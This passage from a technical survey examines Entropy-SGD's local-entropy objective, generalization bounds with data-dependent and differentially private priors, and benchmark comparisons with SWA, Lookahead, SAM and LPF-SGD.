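A case with two settings illustrates step 2. Suppose the prior gives each setting probability 1/2, their losses are 0 and 1, and β = 2. The sum of the divergence and β times the expected loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if Q always chooses the zero-loss setting, and 1 if Q equals the prior. Q* gives the zero-loss setting probability 0.88 and lowers the sum to 0.57, which equals −log⟨exp(−βL)⟩.

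Q* is also the distribution that Entropy-SGD's inner loop is meant to sample from. The bound applies to the randomized classifier Q*, but Entropy-SGD outputs the single network w.

### A prior that depends on the data

Entropy-SGD uses the training data to find w, the center of the prior. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires a prior that doesn't depend on those data.

The prior P must be fixed before seeing the labels, or the bound can fail. Suppose a network has memorized 60,000 random yes-or-no labels, and a very narrow P is then centered on its weights. If Q equals P, the divergence and the training error are both zero. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the true error to 0.01%, but the true error is 50%. Such a large failure would be extremely unlikely for any prior fixed in advance, but a search through priors after seeing the labels can find one for which the bound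 fails.

The prior may depend on the source of the data, but not on the particular sample. If w reflected only general features of handwritten digits, the bound could still hold. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely Entropy-SGD fits the sample.

### Training on random labels

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9. They trained one set of networks on the true labels and another on labels drawn at random before training. No classifier can get below 50% error on new random labels, so any training error well below 50% is memorization. The main network was convolutional, with 126,711 weights, adapted from the 2016 tests and trained without dropout.

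SGD had the lowest test error on true labels and memorized random labels most thoroughly. Plain SGLD still overfitted random labels at a thermal noise of 0.01. At 0.05, its training and test errors were nearly equal on both true and random labels, but its error on true labels was fairly high. At 0.1, it learned almost nothing.

Entropy-SGD handled noise better. It overfitted random labels at a thermal noise of 0.005 and below, but at 0.01 it had low error on true labels and memorized little of the random ones. Its test error at 0.01 was still worse than SGD's. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that SGD's advantage may partly reflect years of tuning on the MNIST test set, but they did not examine this further.

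Chaudhari and colleagues used a thermal noise of 0.001 on MNIST and 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and the Penn Tree Bank, both well inside the range where Entropy-SGD memorizes. The theorem also doesn't cover these settings, even for a prior fixed in advance, because it requires λ to exceed 1/2 and therefore β to be below 2M/L_max. The loss in the two-class experiment had a range of 4, so β must be below 30,000 and the thermal noise above 0.008. At 0.01 the theorem applies, but the bound is three times the quantity in brackets.

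Maximizing local entropy at these settings can't guarantee generalization, because the method can memorize random labels. It may still generalize well on real labels, as SGD does even though it can also memorize random ones. The binary perceptron supports the same conclusion, since its dense regions of solutions exist even when the labels are random.

### What the thermal noise does to the objective

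Chaudhari and colleagues set β to 1 in their theory, arguing that γ gives similar control. But β = 2/ε², so the thermal noise ε in their experiments corresponds to a β between 2 million and 200 million.

Dziugaite and Roy calculate that this makes the upper bound on the objective's slope 10⁶ to 10⁸ times larger, so the published argument that local entropy is smoother than the loss no longer holds. Part of the increase comes from the choice of units, because F contains a factor of β. Dividing F by β gives u, whose curvature in a single quadratic valley doesn't depend on β, but this change of units doesn't restore the preference for wide valleys.

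For the two valleys used earlier, with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, the extra penalty for the sharp valley at γ = 1 is (1/2β)(log 1,001 − log 2), or about 3.1/β.

| Thermal noise ε | β | Where it appears | Extra penalty for the sharp valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | Theory of Chaudhari and colleagues | 3.1 |
| 0.09 | 245 | Entropy-SGLD | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | Best setting on both label sets | 0.00016 |
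| 0.001 | 2 million | 2016 tests on MNIST | 0.0000016 |
| 0.0001 | 200 million | 2016 tests on CIFAR-10 and Penn Tree Bank | 0.000000016 |

In the last row, the sharp valley is preferred if it is deeper by more than 0.000000016. Changing γ is not a substitute for changing β, because as γ shrinks, the difference between the two penalties approaches (1/2β) log 1,000, only about 11% more than its value at γ = 1.

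The total penalty is larger in a real network because it adds up over directions. If one valley were 1,000 times as sharp as another in all 1.6 million directions of the CIFAR-10 network, their penalties would differ by about 0.025 at ε = 0.0001. If the valleys differed only in the 5% of directions where the measured curvature wasn't close to zero, the difference would be about 0.001. Differences this small could decide between valleys of nearly equal loss, which may be common among networks that fit all their training data, but they couldn't make up for a noticeably higher loss.

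These figures assume that the inner loop samples its ideal distribution, which it can't do in 20 steps. At the starting settings for MNIST, that distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.07 per weight along a flat direction, but the added noise moves a weight by only about 0.0014 over 20 steps, ignoring momentum. On CIFAR-10, the added noise in one step is equivalent to a random error of about 0.0003 in each weight's gradient. Batch noise could easily be larger than that, in which case ε is a poor guide to the true temperature.

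So neither the calculation for β = 200 million nor the theory for β = 1 fully describes what Entropy-SGD does in practice. Parle left out the added noise and still beat Entropy-SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This suggests that such small thermal noise contributes little, though it isn't a clean test because Parle also coupled several copies of the network.

### Entropy-SGLD

Dziugaite and Roy tried to restore the guarantee by limiting how much w can depend on any one training example. They used differential privacy, originally a way to publish statistics about a dataset without revealing much about anyone in it. An algorithm is ν-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ν. At ν = 0.03, the change is at most about 3%.

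A private choice of w can still reflect patterns that many examples share, but it can't memorize individual labels. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, Dziugaite and Roy (2018) proved that a PAC-Bayes bound still holds, with an extra term, if the prior is chosen privately. In the version they used for Entropy-SGLD, this term is usually about 2ν².

Entropy-SGLD makes w approximately private by adding Gaussian noise to the outer loop as well:

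w ← w + ½ηĝ + √(η/β′) z

Here ĝ is the inner loop's estimate of the gradient of F, z is fresh noise, and β′ is a separate inverse temperature for the outer loop. After enough small steps, w should be a random draw from the distribution proportional to exp(β′F(w, γ)).

The privacy of such a draw depends on how much replacing one training example can change the probability of any outcome. The replacement changes the training loss at any w by at most L_max/M, so it changes F by at most βL_max/M. The probability of any outcome then changes by a factor of at most exp(2β′βL_max/M), where the 2 allows for the change in the normalizing constant.

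Dziugaite and Roy set β′ = 1 and β = √M ≈ 245, which gives ν = 0.033 and adds only about 0.002 to the bound. At the thermal noise of the 2016 MNIST tests, the same formula gives ν = 267, which is too large to provide useful privacy.

On two-class MNIST with true labels, Entropy-SGLD had a test error of about 2%, almost the same as its training error. The PAC-Bayes bound was about 3%. On random labels, Entropy-SGLD did not overfit even after thousands of epochs. Fully connected networks with 0.8 million and 2.4 million weights had nearly the same errors and bounds, so the bound does not simply grow with the number of weights.

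At the same level of privacy, plain SGLD had training and test errors about 3 percentage points higher than those of Entropy-SGLD. With the same limit on memorization, searching for high local entropy therefore found better networks than sampling from the loss directly. This supports the original idea, though at a noise level far above the one practitioners use.

### The convergence assumption and the cost in accuracy

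The 3% bound assumes that the outer loop has converged to its target distribution. The 2018 companion paper shows that w needn't be private if it is close enough to a private draw, because a small shift in a Gaussian prior changes the divergence only slightly. But nobody can measure how close a real run has come. The number of steps needed to converge may also grow exponentially with the inverse temperature.

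Dziugaite and Roy ran the algorithm long after it seemed to have settled and called the resulting bounds optimistic. They saw almost no violations of the bounds, which is reassuring but weak evidence that the sampler had converged, since a loose bound can hold even without convergence. On ten-class MNIST, however, a fully connected network overfit random labels by about 2 percentage points after roughly 1,000 epochs.

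The loss of accuracy is large. On ten-class MNIST, the test error was 3% to 8%, about five to ten times that of the best methods, and learning was much slower than with Entropy-SGD. On CIFAR-10, with the product ββ′ held at 2,000, the best network had a training error of about 6%, a test error of 19% and a bound of 32%. By the formula above, ν is about 0.32, and the resulting privacy penalty is large enough to account for nearly all of the gap between the training error and the bound.

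The companion paper reports the same trade-off for plain SGLD on MNIST. The prior was chosen at an inverse temperature of 1,000, and SGLD then sampled at higher values. At 3,000, the test error was 12% and the bound was 21%. At 100,000, the test error fell to 6%, but the bound rose to 65%.

Differential privacy may be too strict a requirement, because it has to hold for every dataset, including ones with random labels. At a thermal noise of 0.01, Entropy-SGD did well on both label sets but was not private enough to give a useful bound. Dziugaite and Roy suggest looking for a weaker kind of stability.

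### Later bounds without the assumption

The simplest alternative is to split the data, using one part to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. The prior is then independent of the data in the bound, so the bound requires neither privacy nor convergence. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, trained a network on all the data and centered the prior on weights learned from only the first part. This works because early examples strongly influence where SGD ends up, so the two sets of weights are fairly close.

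For networks trained by SGD with Gaussian noise added to the final weights, the best MNIST bound was about 11%, down from the previous published best of 46%. Dziugaite and colleagues also trained networks by minimizing the bound itself. On CIFAR-10 this gave an error of about 20% with a bound of 23%, while the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way had an error of about 16%. The 23% bound is much better than Entropy-SGLD's 32% and doesn't depend on an assumption that can't be checked. They also constructed a problem with 100 training examples in which the best prior that ignores the sample gives a useless bound, while a prior based on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15%.

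Splitting has its own cost, because the bound counts only the examples that didn't help choose the prior. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that the best split may depend on the dataset. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, reduce the waste by writing the final classifier's loss as

(final loss − c × prior's loss) + c × prior's loss,

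where c is a constant chosen without the second part of the data. Only the second part can be used to bound the expression in parentheses, but all the data can be used to bound the last term, because the prior is itself the result of training from an earlier, data-free prior.

Another approach keeps the noise and drops the need for convergence. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, proved that at any time during noisy training, the expected gap between training and test error is at most

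√[(β × initial loss + log(1/δ)) / (2M)]

The divergence between the current distribution and the final one never increases, so the weights can't become too concentrated at any stage. With 60,000 examples, an initial loss of 0.69 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 3.8 percentage points at β = 245, 34 points at β = 20,000, and far above 100 points at β = 2 million.

The result assumes continuous-time training, with a weak pull toward the initial distribution or a bounded range of weights. The general theorem should also cover an idealized Entropy-SGLD with exact gradients and a suitable pull of this kind, since it also targets a Gibbs distribution. The theorem doesn't directly cover gradients estimated from 20 inner steps. Harel and colleagues also stress that noise reduces the gap between training and test error but doesn't necessarily reduce test error.

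### Why the same settings can succeed or fail

A bound that depends only on β and M must hold for random labels as well as true ones. It therefore becomes useless once β is high enough for networks to memorize random labels, even if networks trained on true labels still generalize. When Dziugaite and Roy raised β in Entropy-SGLD on CIFAR-10, the networks eventually memorized random labels almost completely. With true labels, the test error kept falling, and the gap between training and test error never exceeded 20 percentage points.

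Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, offer a way to distinguish the two cases using training data alone. For a fixed prior P, let L̄(b) be the average training loss under the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature b. Then

−log⟨exp(−βL)⟩ = ∫₀^β L̄(b) db

The right-hand side is the area under the curve of training loss against inverse temperature. If the loss falls quickly while b is small, the area is small and so is the bound. With real labels, the loss tends to fall this way because many settings of the weights capture the main pattern. Random labels have no such pattern, so the loss stays high until b is large enough for the network to memorize individual examples.

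In one experiment with 8,000 two-class MNIST images, the training error on true labels fell from 50% to 17% by b = 500 and to 10% by b = 1,000. Maurer and colleagues then scaled their estimate so that it gave a correct bound for random labels. Without this heuristic step, the sampling errors would be too large for a useful bound. On the full ten-class MNIST task, a convolutional network had a test error of 1.8% and a bound of 20%. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020) trains networks by minimizing PAC-Bayes bounds. Its best bound with a data-free prior was 22%, for a network of the same design with a test error of 5.1%.

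The left-hand side of the identity is the quantity that appeared in the proof for local entropy. If P is a Gaussian centered at w, the area equals βu(w), so high local entropy means that even fairly warm sampling around w gives low training loss. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) makes a related connection to volume, proving that the gap between training and true error shrinks as the prior gives more total probability to settings whose training error is similar or lower. This result is the closest of these to the intuition behind wide valleys, but it too requires a prior that doesn't depend on the sample, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a large volume around weights chosen after seeing the labels.

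Any explanation of Entropy-SGD's success on real data therefore has to account for the data. If many settings of the weights capture a real pattern, a wide region of low loss is easy to find and its weights are likely to generalize. SGD benefits from the same structure, which is consistent with the small differences between the two methods on images. At the thermal noise used in the 2016 tests, the explicit reward for width is too small to convincingly explain any remaining advantage. Averaging the inner loop's steps is a more plausible explanation. Comparing Entropy-SGD with and without thermal noise (ε = 0) would show whether the noise adds anything.

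## Entropy-SGD compared with other flatness-seeking optimisers

If averaging explains most of Entropy-SGD's gains, simpler methods that average weights should do about as well. Two such methods, Lookahead and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), do not explicitly reward wide valleys. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and low-pass-filter SGD (LPF-SGD) do, but not in the same way as local entropy. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small radius, and LPF-SGD lowers the average loss under random perturbations. In direct comparisons, SAM and LPF-SGD have usually had lower error than Entropy-SGD.

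### Lookahead and stochastic weight averaging

Lookahead, which Zhang, Lucas, Ba and Hinton introduced in 2019, keeps two sets of weights. The fast weights start at the slow weights w and take K ordinary optimizer steps, ending at w_K. The slow weights then move part of the way toward them,

w ← w + η(w_K − w),

and the fast weights restart from the new w. At η = 0.5, the slow weights move halfway.

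Pittorino and colleagues point out that Entropy-SGD reduces to Lookahead when there is no thermal noise (ε = 0), no pull toward w (γ = 0) and no averaging within the inner loop (a = 1). They define the averaging factor as the weight on the old average, so in their notation it is 0. The exact gradient of local entropy is zero at γ = 0, and the algorithm still trains a network at that value only because it takes a few inner steps and leaves the factor γ out of the outer update.

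The 2016 MNIST runs started close to these settings, with an outer learning rate η of 1. At η = 1, Lookahead sets w to w_K, which is plain SGD apart from any restart of the momentum. So early in those runs, Entropy-SGD differed from SGD mainly in taking a short average at the end of each inner loop.

SWA averages over a much longer stretch of training. Izmailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018, suggest training normally for about 75% of the run and then updating a running average once per epoch:

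w̄ ← (nw̄ + w)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of settings already in the average. In a run of 200 epochs, the final network is the average of about 50 settings. Unlike the average in Entropy-SGD, w̄ does not affect the training path. As Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) explain in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, SGD often moves around a region of good weights without reaching its center, and the average is closer to the center.

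Averaging finds the bottom of a symmetric bowl more accurately, whatever the bowl's width. If one side of a valley is steep and the other gentle, SGD tends to spend more time on the gentle side, so the average shifts toward that side.

Local entropy has the same tendency. Suppose the loss has a vertical wall at w = 0 and rises by 0.1 per unit to the right of it. The minimum is at the wall, but with β = γ = 1 local entropy is highest about 1.8 units to the right. This loss is convex, so the example contradicts a remark by Chaudhari and colleagues that local entropy leaves the minimizer of a convex loss unchanged.

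### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimizing the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

minimize over w: max L(w + s), over all steps s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

They motivate this with a PAC-Bayes theorem. Under some technical conditions, the true loss is at most this maximum plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Finding the maximum exactly would be too slow, so SAM estimates it with a single uphill step:

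1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w on a random batch.
2. Move uphill to w⁺ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g⁺ at w⁺ on the same batch.
4. Return to w and update it with the second gradient: w ← w − ηg⁺.

A one-dimensional valley illustrates the effect. If the curvature is h and the weight is a distance s from the bottom, the ordinary gradient is hs and the SAM gradient is h(s + ρ). The extra hρ makes the weight overshoot the bottom, and it ends up bouncing between two points, each ηhρ/(2 − ηh) from the bottom. With η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, this distance is 0.05 for a curvature of 1,000 and 0.000025 for a curvature of 1. The weight can settle almost at the bottom of the wide valley, but in the sharp one the bouncing keeps the loss at 1.25.

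SAM's usual radius of 0.05 is the length of the whole step, so if the step were spread evenly over 1.6 million weights, each would move by only 0.00004. SAM can detect sharpness at this scale because it moves the weights uphill on the loss instead of in a random direction.

It is less clear that SAM works by minimizing its stated objective. Step 4 ignores how w⁺ changes with w, but when Foret and colleagues included the missing terms in an early experiment, results got worse. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that taking several uphill steps didn't improve accuracy, even though it should give a better estimate of the maximum. With the total radius held fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.93% with one uphill step and 80.65% with four.

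Chen and Zhou point out that SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, which doesn't by itself reduce the maximum loss in the neighborhood. They offer a geometric explanation for why it works anyway. The uphill path from the weights w usually curves, and the second gradient, taken after a step uphill, follows that curve. When applied at w, it therefore points more nearly toward the highest loss in the neighborhood than the first gradient does, so stepping the opposite way moves the weights away from that region. They prove a version of this for a quadratic loss that curves upward in every direction, provided the neighborhood is large enough. After several uphill steps, the last gradient may have turned too far to point toward that region from w.

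### Low-pass-filter SGD

In *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022) minimize the average loss ⟨L(w + s)⟩ over Gaussian perturbations s. They chose this average because it tracked test error best among the sharpness measures they compared. Averaging over nearby points removes fine detail from the loss landscape, as a low-pass filter removes high frequencies from a sound.

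For each update, LPF-SGD splits a batch into M parts, adds fresh noise to the weights for each part, and averages the M gradients. The noise is larger for filters with larger weights, because the same noise could disrupt one filter and barely affect another. Bisla and colleagues found that uniform noise gave worse results.

LPF-SGD can also increase the noise during training, which enlarges its neighborhood, whereas scoping shrinks the neighborhood in Entropy-SGD. Bisla and colleagues argue that flatness matters more as training goes on.

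The theoretical argument for smoothing the loss with noise uses the same stability theorem as the one for Entropy-SGD but needs no assumption about the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the loss has slope at most G and curvature at most S, smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ limits the curvature to the smaller of G/σ and S. With G = 1, S = 40 and σ = 0.1, the limit falls from 40 to 10. The bound on the gap between training and test loss is then smaller than SGD's if σ exceeds G/S and training is long enough, but it applies to the smoothed loss, not the original one.

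### What each method penalizes

At the bottom of a quadratic valley with loss L₀ and curvatures hᵢ, the three objectives are:

- Local entropy: L₀ + (1/2β) Σ log(1 + hᵢ/γ)
- Gaussian smoothing: L₀ + ½σ² Σ hᵢ
- SAM, with the exact maximum: L₀ + ½ρ² × the largest hᵢ

SWA and Lookahead have no corresponding term. The formulas can rank the same minima differently. A lower penalty is better. For example, suppose three minima have equal loss and two directions each, and β, σ and ρ are all 1.

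| Minimum | Curvatures | Local entropy, γ = 1 | Local entropy, γ = 100 | Gaussian smoothing | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 0 | **1.97** | 0.20 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 20 and 20 | 3.04 | 0.18 | 20 | **10** |
| C | 30 and 2 | 2.27 | **0.14** | **16** | 15 |

At γ = 1, each method favors a different minimum. Because local entropy uses a logarithm, extra sharpness adds little to the penalty in a direction that is already sharp. Raising one curvature from 20 to 50 adds 0.44, while a second direction with a curvature of 20 adds 1.52. So local entropy depends heavily on how many directions are sharp. SAM's score depends only on the sharpest direction, and B's would be the same if its second curvature were zero. When γ is much larger than the curvatures, log(1 + h/γ) is close to h/γ, so local entropy ranks minima the same way Gaussian smoothing does.

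A single formula connects the three objectives:

−(1/β) log⟨exp(−βL(w + s))⟩

If the distribution of s stays fixed and β approaches zero, this becomes the average loss, as in LPF-SGD. Positive β, as in Entropy-SGD, gives low losses more weight than high ones, and negative β does the reverse. If s is uniform over a ball of radius ρ, the formula approaches SAM's maximum as β goes to minus infinity. Of the three, local entropy therefore penalises high loss nearby the least, and SAM penalises it the most.

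### Can smoothing replace local entropy?

Chaudhari and colleagues wrote that local entropy can favor a wide minimum over a much deeper narrow one, and that smoothing the loss cannot. The formulas above contradict the second claim. The sharp and wide valleys used earlier have losses of 0 and 0.5 and curvatures of 1,000 and 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the smoothed loss is 500 at the bottom of the sharp valley and 1.0 at the bottom of the wide one. Smoothing favors the wide valley whenever the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.032. The threshold for local entropy at β = 1 is about 0.042, so smoothing favors the wide valley over a slightly larger range of neighborhood sizes.

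Smoothing the loss can create a false minimum between two nearby sharp valleys, as *Entropy-SGD: Biasing Gradient Descent Into Wide Valleys* warns, but so can local entropy. Suppose the loss is 10 everywhere except in two narrow holes at −1 and +1, where it is 0. With noise of standard deviation 1 or more, a random step is most likely to land in a hole if it starts at 0, halfway between them. The smoothed loss and the local-entropy objective therefore both have their minimum at 0, where the actual loss is 10. Whenever a loss has only two values, both objectives depend only on the chance of landing on the lower one, so they rank all points identically.

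The two methods can rank neighborhoods differently when the loss takes more values. The earlier neighborhood, with loss 0 in one half and 10 in the other, has a smoothed loss of 5 but a local-entropy score of only 0.69. A neighborhood with loss 1 throughout scores 1 on both. Smoothing therefore favors the second neighborhood, while local entropy favors the first, which most people would call less flat.

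Gaussian smoothing also has a practical advantage, because its penalty doesn't shrink as β grows. At γ = 1 and the thermal noise of the 2016 MNIST tests, local entropy gives the sharp valley an extra penalty of about 0.0000016. Gaussian smoothing with noise of 0.01 per weight gives it an extra penalty of 0.05.

### Compute, memory and settings

| Method | Gradients per update | Cost per pass over the data (SGD = 1) | Extra copies of the weights | Work that can run in parallel | Added settings |
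|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 1 | None | Parts of a batch | None |
| SWA | 1 | About 1 | 1 | Parts of a batch | Start and frequency of averaging |
| Lookahead | K | About 1 | 1 | Parts of a batch | K, outer rate |
| Entropy-SGD | 5 to 20 | About 1 | 2 | Parts of a batch | K, inner and outer rates, γ₀, γ₁, ε, a |
| SAM | 2 | About 2 | 1 | Parts of a batch, each with its own uphill step | ρ |
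| LPF-SGD | M, each on 1/M of a batch | 1.1 to 2.0 | 1 | The M gradients | M, noise level, noise growth |

Entropy-SGD computes several gradients per update, but each uses a new batch, so a pass over the data takes about as much computation as with SGD. SAM computes two gradients on each batch, so it takes about twice as much computation as SGD for the same number of passes.

Bisla and colleagues timed one update of a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) on an older graphics card. SGD took 0.29 seconds, SAM took 0.58, and LPF-SGD took from 0.32 (M = 2) to 0.50 (M = 8). LPF-SGD is slower than SGD mainly because it processes the data in smaller pieces.

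The memory column counts the explorer w′ and the average μ as separate copies for Entropy-SGD. Bruno and colleagues say it doubles the memory for weights, presumably because they count only one of them.

Splitting a batch across processors changes what SAM computes. Foret and colleagues let each processor take its own uphill step on its share of the batch, then averaged the gradients. They found this works better than one shared uphill step, so results from one processor and from eight aren't strictly comparable. Entropy-SGD can't run its inner steps at the same time because each starts where the previous one ended. Replicated SGD and Parle get around this by training several copies of the network in parallel.

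### Head-to-head results

The most direct comparison is in the LPF-SGD paper by Bisla and colleagues. Its purpose was to introduce LPF-SGD, but Anna Choromanska co-wrote both it and the original Entropy-SGD paper, so she had a stake in both methods. In the first tests, the researchers trained residual networks without data augmentation, which normally reduces overfitting by randomly altering the training images. The table gives the average validation error over five runs.

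| Data | Network | SGD with momentum | Entropy-SGD | SAM | LPF-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 11.5% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 10.2% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 9.5% | 9.9% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 38.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 34.5% | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 32.7% | 33.5% | 30.7% | 29.9% |
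| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 64.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 59.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 36.5% | 40.9% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Entropy-SGD beat SGD in three of the eight cases, once by only 0.1 points, and did much worse on ImageNet. SAM beat SGD every time, and LPF-SGD had the lowest error in all but one case.

Some of the largest gains depend on training without augmentation. The second set of tests used five stronger networks and three levels of augmentation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table below gives the CIFAR-100 errors with the strongest augmentation, which combines random crops and flips, blanked-out patches and an automatically chosen mix of other changes.

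| Network | SGD with momentum | Entropy-SGD | SAM | LPF-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-8 | 19.3% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| WRN-28-10 | 17.3% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Shake-Shake | 15.7% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| PyramidNet-110 | 16.9% | 15.9% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 14.9% | 15.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Entropy-SGD had a higher error than SGD in at least 24 of the 30 combinations of network, dataset and augmentation, usually by less than a percentage point. SAM and LPF-SGD were about even on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, LPF-SGD matched or beat SAM in every case, though often by only a few tenths of a point. The Shake-Shake and PyramidNet figures come from only two runs each.

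Bisla and colleagues also trained a network to translate German into English. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Adam scored 21.0, while SAM and LPF-SGD, both built on Adam, scored 20.9 and 21.1. These differences are well within the uncertainty. The Adam version of Entropy-SGD did clearly worse, scoring 18.8.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Pittorino and colleagues, in which Entropy-SGD beat SGD on all six networks. Bisla and colleagues used the same code, with five inner steps and a fifth as many outer epochs as SGD, so both groups gave the two methods the same number of data passes. But Pittorino and colleagues lowered the learning rate only after the training error had stopped falling, and sometimes chose γ by hand for each network. In their tests without augmentation, Bisla and colleagues instead divided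 SGD's schedule by five. They tuned γ and the learning rate, but used the same values for every dataset, except for slower scoping on ImageNet. For LPF-SGD, they used different noise levels for CIFAR, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

Entropy-SGD might have done better with more careful tuning. Still, SAM beat SGD in every test without augmentation at its default radius of 0.05, while Entropy-SGD seems to need tuning for each task. In both studies, Entropy-SGD lowered the error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, by 0.6 points in one and 1.0 in the other.

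SAM also had twice as much computation as SGD in these tests. That probably doesn't explain its advantage, because Foret and colleagues let SGD train for twice as many epochs and reported the better of its two results. With basic augmentation, SAM lowered the error of WRN-28-10 from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. In the corresponding CIFAR-100 test, Bisla and colleagues found a drop from 19.1% to 17.4%. They used a single processor and left out some other training aids, which may account for the smaller gain.

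### SAM and SWA across 42 tasks

In 2022, Kaddour and colleagues compared SWA, SAM and their combination on 42 image, language and graph tasks. They left out Entropy-SGD on the grounds that it needs 5 to 20 gradients per update and that such methods had not improved performance. The second reason was a fair reading of the 2016 image results, but the first is weaker because the extra gradients use new data.

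SAM did better than SWA on language tasks, and SWA did better on graph tasks. On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 80.9% by 1.6 points and SAM raised it by 1.8. When existing models were fine-tuned on ten language tasks, such as answering questions or classifying text, SAM was among the best methods in seven and SWA in none. On 12 graph tasks, such as predicting the properties of molecules, SWA beat the ordinary optimizer in ten and SAM clearly did so in only four. SWA is therefore a sensible first choice for graphs, and it needs half as much computation as SAM. SWA did little for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

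Averaging the weights along a SAM run, which combines SWA and SAM, raised WRN-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.2 points. Kaddour and colleagues note that the combination beat the worse of SWA and SAM in 39 of the 42 tasks, which makes it a safe choice but not necessarily the best one. Across all methods and tasks, score changes ranged from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of 2.6.

They also measured the largest curvature at the WRN-28-10 solutions, which was 673 for SGD, 265 for SWA, 237 for SAM and 117 for SWA and SAM combined. The loss stayed low along the straight line between the SGD and SWA solutions, but a high barrier separated the SGD and SAM solutions. SAM had found a different, flatter valley but ended near one of its steep sides, which explains why averaging improved its solution further.

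### SAM and local entropy since 2024

A network may not need SAM for most of its training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained image networks with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. For WRN-16-8 on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout, and reduced the largest curvature of the loss almost as much. In a 200-epoch run, five epochs of SAM add about 2.5% to the computation, while using SAM throughout adds 100%.

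Their analysis suggests that SAM quickly leaves the minimum that SGD found and moves to a flatter point in the same valley. In a toy network with two weights u and v, every point with v = 0 is a minimum, with curvature tanh²(u). SGD stopped at a sharp point on this line, and SAM then moved toward smaller u. The curvature falls from 0.93 at u = 2 to 0.21 at u = 0.5, so flatter minima can be close by with no barrier in between.

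Using SAM only early in training had little effect on the final network. This result fits LPF-SGD, which increases its noise during training, better than it fits scoping, which gives Entropy-SGD its widest neighborhood at the start. But nobody has established that using Entropy-SGD only early in training also has little effect, and the averaging in its inner loop could help early training for reasons unrelated to flatness.

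Researchers are still improving SAM. Chen and Zhou's version, XSAM, tests 20 to 40 directions, ranging from the first gradient to the second and beyond, and moves away from the one with the highest loss. Because it tests them only once per epoch, training takes only about 1% longer than with SAM (2.43 hours instead of 2.40 in one test). On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reached 78.6% accuracy with SGD, 80.9% with SAM and 81.2% with XSAM. SGD was at a disadvantage because Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM, then reused them for the other methods where they could. XSAM also beat SAM by 0.2 points on ImageNet and by 0.3 BLEU points on a small translation task.

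Flatness may not fully explain why SAM works. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied simple networks in which each input feature is multiplied by a product of weights, one per layer. With one layer, SAM and gradient descent end up with the same classifier. With two layers and a single training example whose features have values 1 and 2, a network trained by gradient descent learns to rely on the larger feature. From some starting points, a network trained with SAM relies on the smaller feature first and shifts to the larger one only later. Real training stops after a limited time, so SAM could change which features the network uses, in addition to any effect on flatness. These networks are far simpler than practical ones, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that wide valleys explain all of SAM's gains.

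The language tests above all involve fine-tuning or translation with models that are small by 2026 standards, so they provide little evidence about training a large language model from scratch. SAM also has a more specialized use in unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained language model. Chen and Zhou cite 2025 work by Fan and colleagues that uses SAM to make the removed knowledge harder to restore with further training. Flatness is a natural goal here because it should make small changes to the weights less likely to bring the knowledge back.

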